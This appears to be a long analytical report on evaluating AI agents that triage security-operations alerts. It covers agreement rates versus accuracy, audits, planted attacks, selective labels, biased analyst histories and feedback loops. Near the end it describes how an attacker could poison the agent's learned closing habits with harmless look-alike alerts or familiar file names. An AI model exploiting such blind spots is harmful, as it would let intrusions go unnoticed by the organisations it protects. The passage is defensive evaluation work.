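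Khanna and colleagues' research system reached 82.6 percent accuracy when it had to give a verdict on every alert in the test week. This is compatible with the 98 percent figure for Charlotte AI, because the product may use a different model, more evidence or an easier mix of alerts. Coverage could also explain some of the gap if the 98 percent excludes low-confidence verdicts. It isn't clear from CrowdStrike's two announcements which of these applies.

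CrowdStrike's summary of that research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, presents the increase from 21.8 to 64.8 percent of benign alerts closed as a gain at 98 percent precision, but the paper reports those figures for different periods. Precision was 98 percent on the two weeks used to set the threshold. The 64.8 percent comes from the following week, when precision was 90.8 percent. Readers of the summary would expect about 2 malicious alerts among every 100 closed, while the test found about 9.

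### Comparing vendors

Rapid7 (2025) advertises an accuracy of 99.93 percent for an agent that shows analysts a suggested disposition. Comparing this with CrowdStrike's lower figure means little without knowing the mix of alerts behind each. In the large SOC cited in Ndichu and colleagues' survey, real attacks were so rare that closing every alert as a false alarm would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

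Elastic reports a much lower figure, 92 percent of verdicts correct in its own SOC, up from 60 percent. It kept the same model but gave its agents more context, including the investigation guide for each detection rule, data on user risk, and analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule in the previous 30 days. The guide and the user data may help an agent understand an alert. The closure reasons also show it what the analysts usually decide, so if the agent is scored against their verdicts, its score could rise even where they had been closing real attacks.

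## Checking who was right when humans can be wrong

An agent can have a perfect agreement rate with its analysts while closing the same attacks they mistakenly closed. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 100 threats. The analysts escalate 80 of the threats and 200 benign alerts, and close everything else. Three agents run in silent shadow mode on the same alerts. The first makes exactly the same decisions as the analysts. The second also escalates 15 of the 20 threats they missed. The third matches the analysts except that it closes 15 of the 80 threats they caught.

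| Agent | Agreement rate | Threats escalated | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 80 | 80% |
| Copy with 15 more threats | 99.85% | 95 | 95% |
| Copy with 15 fewer threats | 99.85% | 65 | 65% |

The agent that copies human decisions ranks first on agreement with them. The other two agents tie, although one catches 30 more threats than the other. The 15 threats that this agent catches and the humans missed are counted as errors.

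To tell these agents apart, the company needs to judge both agent and analyst against a reference standard, which is the best available determination of what each case really was. It should also measure how often its analysts agree with one another, because an 87 percent agreement rate between agent and analyst means little without the rate between two analysts for comparison.

### How often analysts agree with each other

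*'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct measurement of agreement between analysts. Ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven judged 200 alerts, five following a structured investigation process and five working as usual. Two analysts from each group independently decided whether each alert deserved escalation. Cohen's kappa was 0.52 with the process (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.68) and 0.45 without it (0.28 to 0.64). Given how often each group escalated, this means the two analysts agreed on roughly 87 percent of alerts with the process and 89 percent without it.

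Analysts who followed the process agreed with each other about as often as the control group did, but they were right more often, a difference the kappas could not show. On the 50 alerts for which the team had reference labels, they gave the correct verdict 92 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the control group. The whole difference came from attack alerts, where analysts who followed the process made 5 mistakes in 44 verdicts and the control group made 15. Some of the gap may be due to the people rather than the process, because the team gave the process to the first five recruits and used the next five as the control group.

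In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own alert history and 30 minutes to judge them. The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right and left three blank. Comparing the verdicts listed in the paper shows that 281 of the 363 pairs of verdicts on the same case match, or 77 percent. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, but three dismissed a real alert about a machine contacting an attacker's server. The researchers chose cases of varying difficulty, so two analysts working through an ordinary queue would probably agree more often.

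Moosmann and her co-authors searched 257 documents and found only one earlier study in which SOC practitioners judged alerts and explained their verdicts. That study, *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025), tested a support tool with four analysts, who by Moosmann's count got 36 of 40 verdicts right. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) recorded 400 investigations, with two analysts on each alert, but reported how the analysts worked rather than how often their verdicts matched. Its 88 percent reliability figure applies to two researchers who coded the transcripts.

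Agreement can also be much lower. At the Indonesian telecoms operator, the two analysts who escalated 62 and 17 percent of the same alerts can have agreed on at most 55 percent of them. High agreement can also be almost uninformative. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), two reviewers independently checked 693 warnings from a code scanner and agreed on 98.3 percent, with a kappa of zero. Nearly all the warnings were genuine, so a reviewer who marked every warning as genuine without reading it would have agreed with a careful colleague about as often.

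### What human agreement can and cannot limit

If two analysts reach the same verdict on 87 percent of alerts, an agent that matches each of them on 87 percent differs from them no more than they differ from each other. A company that demanded 95 percent agreement would be holding the agent to a standard its own analysts don't meet. Human agreement is therefore a sensible benchmark for the agent's agreement rate, but it doesn't limit how often the agent can be right.

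When two analysts give different yes-or-no verdicts on an alert, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of alerts, their error rates add up to at least d, so their average is at least d/2. With 13 percent disagreement, the average error rate is at least 6.5 percent. It may be much higher, because both analysts can be wrong on alerts where they agree. This minimum doesn't apply to an automated agent, which may make different mistakes or fewer of them.

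Suppose two analysts are each right on 90 percent of alerts and make their mistakes independently. They agree on:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If two analysts are each right on 90 percent of alerts but make different mistakes, an agent that is always right would agree with each of them on 90 percent of alerts. An exact copy of one analyst would agree with that analyst on every alert and still be wrong on 10 percent. If the two analysts made identical mistakes, they would agree with each other on every alert, but each would still be right on only 90 percent.

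*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports an agent that recognised 97.1 percent of 475 real threats and dismissed 73.4 percent of 319 false alarms. The paper puts experienced analysts at 85 to 90 percent for threats and 70 to 80 percent for false alarms. It attributes those ranges only to "SOC operational data" and doesn't report having analysts judge the same cases, so the comparison is weak evidence that the agent beat people. But the paper scores the agent against labels for the cases themselves, so the agent could in principle score higher than any analyst.

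### Second reviews and expert verdicts

A company can start building a reference standard by having a second analyst review cases without seeing the agent's or a colleague's verdicts. This takes as much time as the original triage. Kersten and colleagues estimated in 2023 that each alert takes ten minutes. At that pace, a second review of all 10,000 alerts in the example would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person.

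If the second analyst also catches 80 percent of threats, and the two make mistakes independently, together they can expect to find 96 of the 100. But colleagues with the same training and daily queue tend to miss the same threats. In the Eindhoven experiment, two analysts dismissed an alert about the Dridex malware because alerts from that kind of detection rule had usually been false alarms. If the company had used one analyst to check the other, it would have recorded an agreement.

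An expert with more experience and time may do better, but experts are scarce. The senior analyst in Eindhoven labelled only 50 of the 200 alerts, because labelling them all would have taken too much time away from the SOC's regular work. It also matters whether the expert comes from inside the team. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, an outside expert might well call a student's tunnel suspicious when the staff know it is ordinary. An expert from inside the team knows about the tunnels but may share the team's habits.

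The company should give the adjudicating expert the stored copy of the original evidence, not just the two verdicts and the reasons on the ticket. In Moosmann's study, only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation. One analyst wrote, "action was prevented, it is OK". An expert who relied on such notes would be judging how well analysts write. The company should also hide which verdict came from the agent, in case the expert trusts or distrusts software on principle.

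### Auditing the cases where everyone agreed

To save the expert's time, a company may ask for adjudication only of alerts on which the agent and analyst disagree. With the better agent from the example, the expert spends about two and a half hours on 15 alerts and finds that all of them are threats. Together with the 80 threats that both sides escalated, the company knows of 95, all of which the agent caught. The agent's recall therefore appears to be 100 percent instead of the true 95, and the analysts' appears to be 84 percent instead of 80.

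The other five threats lie among the 9,705 alerts that both agent and analysts closed. Reviewing disagreements will never uncover them, however good the expert is. The company has to audit some of the agreed closures, and a small random sample is unlikely to contain a rare threat. If it checks 300 of them, the chance of including at least one of the five is:

1 − (1 − 300/9,705)⁵ ≈ 14.5%

That assumes the auditor recognises any threat in the sample. If the auditor misses one in five, as the analysts did, the chance falls to about 12 percent. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one threat, the company would have to check about 4,370 closures, which would take about 730 hours at ten minutes each.

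A clean audit is therefore easy to misread. If an audit of 300 closures finds no threats, there could still be up to about 95 threats among all 9,705 closures, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An agent that caught 95 threats and missed another 95 would have a recall of 50 percent. The audit does rule out a much larger failure, such as an agent that wrongly closes one alert in twenty.

The company can improve its odds by sampling more heavily where a missed threat is more likely or would do more harm, such as closures in which the agent had low confidence or alerts about payment servers and stored credentials. Suppose four of the five threats are among the 1,000 closures in which the agent's confidence was lowest. Checking 300 of those at random would give a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of finding at least one. But this sample can't reveal an attack that the agent closed with complete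 confidence, so part of the audit should still sample from all closures at random. When the company estimates the total number of missed threats, it also has to weight each finding by how many closures it represents. For example, one threat found in a random sample of 100 from the other 8,705 closures counts as about 87 missed threats in the estimate.

### Planted attacks

If real threats are too rare to find by auditing, the company can create some. *SAIBERSOC* (2020), by Rosso and colleagues, describes a method that injects synthetic attacks into a SOC and scores the analysts' reports. Analysts are scored on identifying the attack, which means naming the attacker's and victims' network addresses, and on investigating it, which means describing how the attacker scouted the network, broke in, delivered the malicious software and controlled it. Whoever planted the attack knows all the answers,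 so the reports can be checked without treating anyone's verdict as the truth.

Kersten's team used this tool in a 2023 study because real attacks were too rare in the SOC's data. They took recordings of network traffic from ten malware infections, changed the victims' addresses to unused ones in the monitored network, and replayed the traffic to the sensors. This triggered 22 alerts without infecting any machine. The team mixed these with 178 alerts from the network's ordinary traffic, so that every batch of 20 alerts contained one attack.

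Preparing realistic attacks takes skilled work, and in a live SOC somebody has to step in before a colleague responds to a planted attack by waking the directors or shutting down a server. The results also apply only to the kinds of attack planted. All ten attacks planted in Eindhoven were malware infections, so they would not show whether an agent recognises an employee stealing files through a normal account. A planted attack may also be unusually easy to spot, for instance because a supposed laptop at an unused address has no history.

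The sample of planted attacks is also often small. If an agent catches all ten, its recall on attacks of that kind could plausibly be as low as 74 percent, since an agent with that recall would catch all ten about one time in twenty. The company should count attacks rather than alerts, because an agent that recognises one alert from an intrusion will often recognise the others.

### Later incidents and the records they leave

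Later events sometimes show whether a case was a real attack. For example, an intruder may demand a ransom, or investigators may trace a theft of customer data back to an alert that an analyst had closed. Collecting this evidence takes little work beyond connecting the incident to the original alert, and the evidence doesn't depend on what the agent or the analyst believed at the time. However, it may arrive long after the learning mode has ended.

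It is also incomplete, which makes the people who closed the alerts look more accurate than they were. The company learns outcomes mainly for the cases people chose to investigate, a problem researchers call selective labels. When nothing follows a closure, the alert may have been harmless, the attack may have failed, or the intruder may still be in the network. A company that records all of these as benign will count some wrong closures as correct, for both the analysts and the agent. If only 4 of the 20 threats the analysts missed in the example are ever discovered, the analysts' recall will appear to be 80 out of 84, or 95 percent.

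Even a thorough record can be wrong. Moosmann's team checked all six cases against incident documents and the SOC's database of machines. They classified one, about Windows connectivity checks, as a false alarm, but wrote in a footnote that the machine should never have sent such traffic and that the alert was a true alarm. If the footnote is right, nine verdicts that the team scored as correct were wrong and three that it scored as wrong were correct, so the number of correct verdicts falls from 60 to 54 out of 72. The analysts' agreement with each other is 77 percent either way.

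### Five approaches that missed the same attacks

A second AI system would be cheaper than a second analyst and would not get tired. One experiment gives some idea of how independent such a check would be. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network in which the attacks were labelled. Of the 1,247 alerts selected, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 did not. Five approaches to investigation, all using the language model GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, then decided whether to close or escalate each alert without access to the labels.

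Each of the five approaches missed at least 40 percent of the 225 attack alerts, and the worst missed 70 percent. All five approaches caught the same 32 alerts, and 26 alerts were missed by all five. If the approaches had made mistakes independently at the same rates, at most about nine alerts would have been missed by all five. So some alerts were hard for every approach, much as some are hard for every analyst in a team.

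All five approaches closed the same 905 alerts, of which 879 were benign and 26 were attacks. A company that sent only disagreements to an expert would never look at those 26. Escalating every alert that at least one approach escalated would catch the other 199 attacks, a recall of 88 percent, but would also send analysts 143 benign alerts. A majority vote might not help. One approach runs three investigations and takes the most common verdict, and it missed 54 percent of the attacks, compared with 40 percent for the approach that makes a few searches and answers in one pass.

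The investigation records suggest that some of the shared mistakes came from empty search results, which the approaches often treated as a sign that nothing had happened. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong address or the wrong hour. ReAct, an approach in which each result guides the next search, closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records at all and 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something.

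Four of the five also had fewer successful searches behind their closures than behind their escalations:

| Approach | How it decides | Successful searches before closing | Successful searches before escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | No difference | No difference |
| ReAct | Each result guides the next search | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Self-Consistency | Majority verdict of three ReAct runs | 2.84 | 3.66 |
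| Self-Refine | Reviews its own verdict and may change it | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Asks itself checking questions and may change its verdict | 1.68 | 2.55 |

Some of this may be harmless, because most closures were correct and an obviously benign alert needs little investigation. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues also recorded analysts taking about half as many steps on alerts that didn't involve a successful attack. But a mistaken closure is harder to correct than an unnecessary escalation.

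Having a system check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. When Self-Refine reviewed its verdicts, it corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct verdicts to wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. In most of Self-Refine's changes, the review found no new records and only reinterpreted the evidence it already had, so a company shouldn't count this kind of check as a second opinion.

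The miss rates call for some caution. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer model might investigate better. More importantly, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker scanning a web server for hidden directories or for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. The Eindhoven SOC tells its analysts to dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing machines, so some of these "misses" might be correct closures under its rules. A company has to decide whether its reference standard records which alerts came from an attacker or which ones somebody should have escalated, because an agent can score well on one and badly on the other.

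Tsegai and colleagues also built AIDA, a system that requires stronger evidence before it closes an alert. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the investigator's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, including 3 of the 26 that all five approaches had missed, and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. Unlike four of the five approaches, it made more successful searches for its closures than for its escalations.

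The higher recall must come from how the investigator gathers and weighs evidence, not from the independent challenge. The deciding agent overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly cancelling the escalation of a benign alert. It never escalated an attack that the investigator had proposed to close.

In another test, on a different recorded network, AIDA missed one attack. Its investigator agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attacker's scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The other two agents worked from that same record, and all three agreed to close the case.

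## How poor or biased past decisions pass into the agent

A company that discovers it wrongly closed a ticket for a real attack can correct the ticket, but an agent that has already learned from it may keep closing tickets for similar attacks. *Coaching AI agents*, an opinion article in Help Net Security, says that the more mature systems request incident logs, internal documents and even chat histories to adapt to an organisation, and warns that an agent left unchecked can reinforce incorrect assumptions. Extra data cancels out some kinds of mistake but entrenches others, so whether the company can undo the damage depends on how the mistakes got into the records.

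### Fatigue, bulk closure and rubber-stamped approvals

An analyst finds 400 new alerts about unusual sign-ins. Such alerts are nearly always harmless, so the analyst selects them all, marks them "benign activity" and closes them with one click. The log now contains 400 dispositions, each with a name, a time and a reason, although the analyst made at most one decision. An algorithm that learns from individual tickets will give those 400 far more weight than the 12 sign-in alerts a colleague spent two hours investigating.

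The number of alerts makes this hard to avoid. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC received over four years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reports that this SOC received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and that 49 percent were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business explanation. If each alert took ten minutes, as Kersten and colleagues estimated for the SOC in Eindhoven, 24,000 alerts would be a day's work for 500 people. A SOC with that many alerts has to dismiss most of them without reading each one.

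Ndichu and colleagues list the habits analysts fall into under this pressure: suppressing whole groups of alerts with blanket rules, skimming the queue by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity score a tool assigns. Their source is *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of how SOC analysts see their alarms. The analysts in that study also felt that their decisions got worse during long runs of false alarms, though this is their impression and not a measurement of their mistakes. An agent that watches analysts skim by severity will learn to treat a low score as a reason to close an alert, even if an attentive analyst would have looked at the evidence.

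A company can measure the effect itself. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in decision quality as

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is the share of alerts an analyst classifies correctly t hours into a shift. If an analyst is right on 92 percent of alerts in the first hour and 84 percent in the seventh, the decline is 8 percentage points, and the company could leave late-shift decisions out of the training data. But calculating Q requires a reference standard. The survey's other measure, the uninvestigated rate, is the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision. A company could calculate that from the log alone, except that bulk closure distorts it. The 400 sign-in alerts from Monday all have a recorded decision, so they would count as investigated.

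Managers may also approve permissions without reading them during access reviews. A manager who has to confirm 200 permissions by Friday may click "approve all" after three minutes, less than a second per permission. An agent trained on such reviews will learn that managers approve everything. To find out who is reading, the company can add a few entries that any careful manager would refuse, such as a permission for someone who left last year. These entries should be attached to dummy accounts so that approving them does no harm. If a manager approves them, the company should leave that whole review out of the training data.

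### Random and consistent mistakes

Some careless decisions do little harm because correct ones outnumber them. Suppose analysts wrongly close 20 percent of a certain kind of attack alert, each independently of the others, and the agent adopts whatever the majority did. The chance that the majority was wrong is about 6 percent with five such alerts in the log and about 0.04 percent with 25.

If the whole team wrongly believes that these alerts are harmless, the analysts will close all 25, and another 25,000 closed alerts would only make the agent more confident in the same mistake. The agent then applies the mistake as a policy, more consistently than the analysts, who might have had doubts when they were less busy.

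Fatigue is partly random and partly consistent. Nobody can predict which alert a tired analyst will skip, but the mistake nearly always consists of closing it. Let p be the probability that an attentive analyst escalates an alert with evidence x, and s the share of such alerts that analysts close without reading. Then:

P(escalate | x) = (1 − s) × p

If analysts close 30 percent of these alerts unread and escalate 60 percent of those they read carefully, the recorded escalation rate is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent. An agent that follows the majority decision will therefore close every such alert, although it would have escalated them all if it had learned only from the careful decisions. More data doesn't correct this, because it only makes the agent's estimate of the 42 percent rate more precise.

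Giving more weight to missed escalations helps here. At a weight of 50 to 1, the threshold is about 2 percent, so the agent would still escalate these alerts unless analysts closed about 97 percent of them unread.

Averaging out errors also requires repeated decisions on similar cases. A company might see a particular attack on its payment server once in three years. If the analyst on duty was tired that night and made a poor decision, the log contains no other decision to offset it.

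### Selective labels

A decision log also misleads because the company rarely learns what the unread alerts were. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive. Analysts close 990 without reading them and investigate 10, of which 2 turn out to be threats. The log contains 2 threats among 1,000 alerts, or 0.2 percent, while among the investigated alerts the share is 20 percent. If q is the unknown share of threats among the 990 unread alerts, the true share is:

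(2 + 990q) / 1,000

Without further assumptions, q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true share is between 0.2 and 99.2 percent. General knowledge about networks makes 99.2 percent implausible, but nothing in these 1,000 tickets rules it out.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail to describe this difficulty. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release people at random. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem wherever people screen cases in or out. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that, as a result, the data for testing a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

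Training suffers as well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates something narrower than its users intend. In a SOC, the model would estimate how likely an alert is to be a threat given that an analyst already found it suspicious, but the company would apply that estimate to alerts no analyst found suspicious.

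#### What it takes to correct for selection

Statisticians can correct for selection under two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses to obtain exact estimates instead of a range. The first is that the alerts analysts investigated were no more likely to be threats than uninvestigated alerts with the same recorded evidence. The second is that every kind of alert had some chance of being investigated.

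Both assumptions are doubtful in a SOC. The first may fail because an analyst may investigate after a colleague mentions a strange phone call, which the log doesn't record. The 2018 paper on expert consistency argues that the second fails because people choose cases by predicting the outcome, so some cases have almost no chance of a label. If analysts close every alert from a noisy rule in bulk, reweighting cannot show what those alerts were.

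Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a way around part of this problem, called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers revealing more outcomes than others. To apply it to a SOC, suppose Ana and Ben each receive 10,000 alerts at random from the same queue. Ana investigates 1,000 of hers and finds 40 threats, while Ben investigates 400 and finds 22. The company has the agent rank Ana's 1,000 investigated alerts by how suspicious they are and keeps the top 400. If those include 31 threats, the agent has found more than Ben with the same number of investigations.

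The comparison makes the agent look somewhat better than it is, because Ana had already discarded 9,000 alerts before the agent chose among the rest. It also requires the queue to assign alerts at random, which it doesn't if Ana gets all the alerts about payment servers. The 2017 paper reports experiments on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, not on security alerts.

Another approach treats an unread closure as unlabelled instead of benign. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes methods for data in which the chance that a positive case gets a label depends on its features. For alerts, that chance is

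e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = +1)

where y = +1 means that the alert is a threat and s = 1 that somebody identified it as one. If analysts identify half of the threats on payment servers and one in twenty on test machines, each identified threat stands for two on payment servers and for 20 on test machines. But the company can't estimate e(x) without some idea of how many threats it missed. If analysts in fact identify only one in a hundred on test machines, the multiplier should have been 100.

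The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose the company checks 100 of the 990 unread alerts and finds no threats. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the other 890 then contain at most about 27 threats, so threats make up between 0.2 and about 3 percent of all 1,000 alerts. This range is far narrower than before, and the checks take about 17 hours at ten minutes per alert. They also give the agent outcomes for alerts that looked boring, which it otherwise lacks. However, a small audit may well miss a rare attack.

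### Harsher treatment of some users and departments

Suppose contractors and permanent employees each set off 1,000 alerts, and each group's alerts include 10 real threats. The analysts distrust contractors. They investigate 200 of the contractors' alerts and find 8 threats, but only 50 of the employees' alerts, among which they find 4. What the agent learns from this history depends on which label the company gives it:

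| What the agent learns to predict | Contractors | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an analyst investigated the alert | 20% | 5% |
| Whether the log records a threat, with unread alerts counted as benign | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Whether an investigated alert was a threat | 4% | 8% |
| True share of threats | 1% | 1% |

Suppose contractors and employees are equally risky, but analysts investigate contractors four times as often. An agent that imitates the analysts will do the same. An agent that learns from recorded threats will rate contractors as twice as dangerous, because the analysts looked harder for threats among them. An agent trained only on investigated alerts will instead rate employees as twice as dangerous, because analysts investigated employees only when the evidence was strong, so a larger share of those alerts turned out to be threats.

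Both errors do harm. Contractors lose access more often while somebody investigates them, and six threats from employees go unnoticed, compared with two from contractors.

Deleting the field that marks someone as a contractor may not help, since an email address or supplier name can reveal the same fact. The company may also have good reason to treat some groups differently. An unexpected sign-in to a payroll account can do more damage than one to a warehouse account, so stricter treatment of payroll staff may be sensible.

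A SOC cannot determine from statistics on its log alone whether analysts treat groups differently because of prejudice or policy. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference in diagnoses between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests a closer review of a subset of records, comparison with other outcomes, or a planned experiment. For a simple experiment, a SOC could prepare two copies of a case that differ only in whether the user is a contractor, then randomly assign them to different analysts. If analysts escalate the contractor's copy more often, someone in charge should decide whether the difference is justified. The company can write a justified difference down as a rule, but the agent shouldn't learn from decisions that reflect an unjustified one.

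### Norms that outlive their reason

A decision that was right when an analyst made it can be wrong two years later. Detection rules provide the best evidence of how long such decisions last. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a case in which a rule meant to detect the theft of passwords from a computer's memory kept raising false alarms about a standard Windows program. In November 2021, a maintainer added one line to the rule to exclude that program, and the rule has excluded it since.

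Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. These counts are approximate because a program identified the exclusions. A comparison with hand-assigned labels suggests that about 83 percent of the changes it flagged were real and that it found 91 percent of the real changes.

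An old exclusion may still be correct, so its age doesn't prove that it is harmful. But maintainers were no more likely to withdraw an exclusion where a mistake would matter more, which suggests neglect. The collection covers 329 attack techniques but has only one rule for 84 of them, and exclusions in those rules lasted about as long as exclusions elsewhere. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran attribute this pattern to the work involved. The person facing the noise has a reason to add an exclusion, while removing one requires somebody to find out what it was for and whether anything now depends on it.

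An agent that learns from analysts' past decisions also learns from their gaps and outdated habits. When an exclusion suppresses an alert, the alert never enters the queue, so the log contains no decision about it. Analysts' habits, like exclusions, can also outlast the reasons for them. Suppose analysts spent two years closing alerts about scripts run by the finance department's invoicing add-in because the scripts were ordinary. If the department stops using the add-in, those closures remain in the log, and the agent may keep closing alerts about such scripts when only an attacker would still run one.

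The obvious remedy for outdated decisions is to train on recent ones, as REFINE does when it writes a new skill. Loris Degioanni, chief technology officer of the cloud-security company Sysdig, goes further in TechNadu's *Cloud Security Automation Still Depends on Human Judgment*, arguing that in cloud systems last week's baseline is already out of date. He has an interest in making this claim because Sysdig sells monitoring that relies on current data. Training only on very recent decisions would also remove most examples of rare attacks. It may be better to give each learned reason for closing an alert an expiry date, after which an analyst has to confirm that the reason still applies.

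### Learning who handled the ticket

An agent can predict decisions well from facts that did not influence them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An algorithm trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light while ignoring pedestrians. When the algorithm drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. An algorithm that cannot see the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

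A SOC's tickets contain similar cues. Suppose the shift leader gives the alerts that look worst to Maria, the most experienced analyst, who escalates 40 of the 100 she receives each week. Her colleagues escalate 18 of the other 900. Because the escalation rate is 40 percent for Maria's alerts and 2 percent for the rest, an algorithm may rely heavily on the "assigned to" field. As long as the shift leader keeps assigning tickets this way, the agent will appear to have learned triage. When Maria goes on holiday, or the agent receives alerts before anybody has assigned them, it may start closing the ones she would have escalated.

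The shift leader fills in the assignee field before the decision, so a timestamp cut-off that removes information written afterwards would not remove it. The company can look for such shortcuts by copying a set of tickets, changing only the assignee, and checking whether the agent's verdicts change. The queue name, the time of day and the ticket template are worth testing in the same way. If changing a field that should be irrelevant changes a verdict, the company should remove that field and retrain the agent.

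Sometimes the field is partly relevant. The night shift may escalate more alerts because attackers prefer the night, or because a cautious analyst works then. De Haan and colleagues resolve such ambiguities with interventions. Their algorithm either tries out different policies and observes the results or asks the expert about selected situations. During a learning mode, a company could do something similar by giving Maria randomly chosen alerts for a few weeks. If she escalates a far smaller share of those than of her usual alerts, the shift leader's selection explains most of the difference between her and her colleagues.

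### The agent's closures as training data

Once the agent closes alerts itself, its mistakes can become training examples for its next version. Suppose analysts would escalate 100 of every 1,000 alerts about stored credentials. The agent closes 600 of the 1,000, including 30 that analysts would have escalated, and the analysts escalate the other 70. In the log, the escalation rate has fallen from 10 to 7 percent, and nothing marks the 30 closures as wrong.

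If the company trains the next version on that log, the 30 mistakes count as correct answers. This pushes the new version toward closing such alerts more readily, even if analysts make no further mistakes. When the company scores the new version against the same log, repeating the mistakes raises its score.

With REFINE, the agent could learn from its own past decisions. Chen and colleagues draw each new learning set from the latest production disposal records but do not specify whether these include alerts the agent closed. A company that uses the method should exclude those alerts and send analysts a random share of the alerts the agent would otherwise close, so that the learning set still covers such alerts.

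To keep the labels apart, each one needs a field that records where it came from. Decisions that analysts make after seeing the agent's verdict may partly reflect it, so they should have a different code from decisions made without seeing it. The agent's own closures need a third code. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends similar records for medical data, including how each label arose and whether it depended on one person's discretion. The codes have to be in place before enforcement begins, because a ticket marked "closed as benign" won't show years later whether a person ever read it.

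### When an attacker shapes the history

Analysts' past decisions depend partly on what attackers chose to show them. An intruder who can set off harmless alerts that resemble a planned attack may teach analysts, and through them the agent, that such alerts are safe to close. This can happen even if the analysts judged every alert correctly and the agent learned exactly what they did. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates REFINE's learning data or labels, and leave attempts to exploit a skill's blind spots outside the scope of their work.

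How easily an attacker could exploit a learned habit depends on which facts the habit relies on. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined exclusions that refer to a program's name or location. A program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 percent of them just by having a suitable file name. Another 33.0 percent refer to protected locations, where an attacker would first need permission to write files. These figures are for written exclusions, but a habit of closing alerts because a program has a familiar name has the same weakness.

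A company can require every learned reason for closing an alert to depend on at least one fact that an outsider can't easily control, such as an approved change request or a call to the finance department. It can also limit how many training examples come from a single machine or account, so that one source can't dominate the data by producing hundreds of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues list robustness against attackers among the persistent gaps in research on alert screening, so there is little evidence for either measure.

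### Are inconsistent decisions noise?

When two analysts treat similar alerts differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or both may have had good reasons. Chen and colleagues treat inconsistent dispositions as differing operational standards rather than noise, because analysts in different contexts may legitimately give the same alert different labels. REFINE therefore keeps the conflicting decisions and searches for a condition that explains them. Noise-robust training is instead based on the assumption that each alert has one right answer and that the algorithm should discount decisions that depart from it.

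The view behind REFINE is reasonable when decisions differ for a reason that will apply again. If the university's analysts close alerts about tunnels on student laptops but escalate them on payroll machines, an algorithm that removed the rarer decision as noise would discard a useful rule. The view is less reasonable when the only difference between two alerts is that one arrived at the end of a shift.

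A company can often tell whether its analysts disagree because of different standards or noise by giving them the same cases again a few weeks later, without their earlier verdicts. If each analyst repeats the earlier decision, they probably have different standards. If individual analysts contradict themselves, at least some of the inconsistency is noise. Even stable standards may need correcting. The three analysts at the Indonesian telecoms operator escalated very different shares of the same alerts, and the company can't want all three policies at once, even if each analyst was consistent.

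When analysts have handled similar alerts differently, REFINE's requirement of full recall favours escalation. Suppose a learning set contains ten near-identical alerts from real attacks, of which analysts escalated seven and closed three in a hurry. To reach full recall, the skill has to escalate the seven. It will also escalate the other three, making the careless closures harmless, unless the model finds or invents a condition that separates them. But if the analysts closed all ten, closing them raises the skill's accuracy and leaves its recall at 1.0. The requirement therefore protects against occasional carelessness but not against a mistake the whole team shares. It also means that one overcautious escalation of a harmless alert can force the skill to escalate every alert like it.

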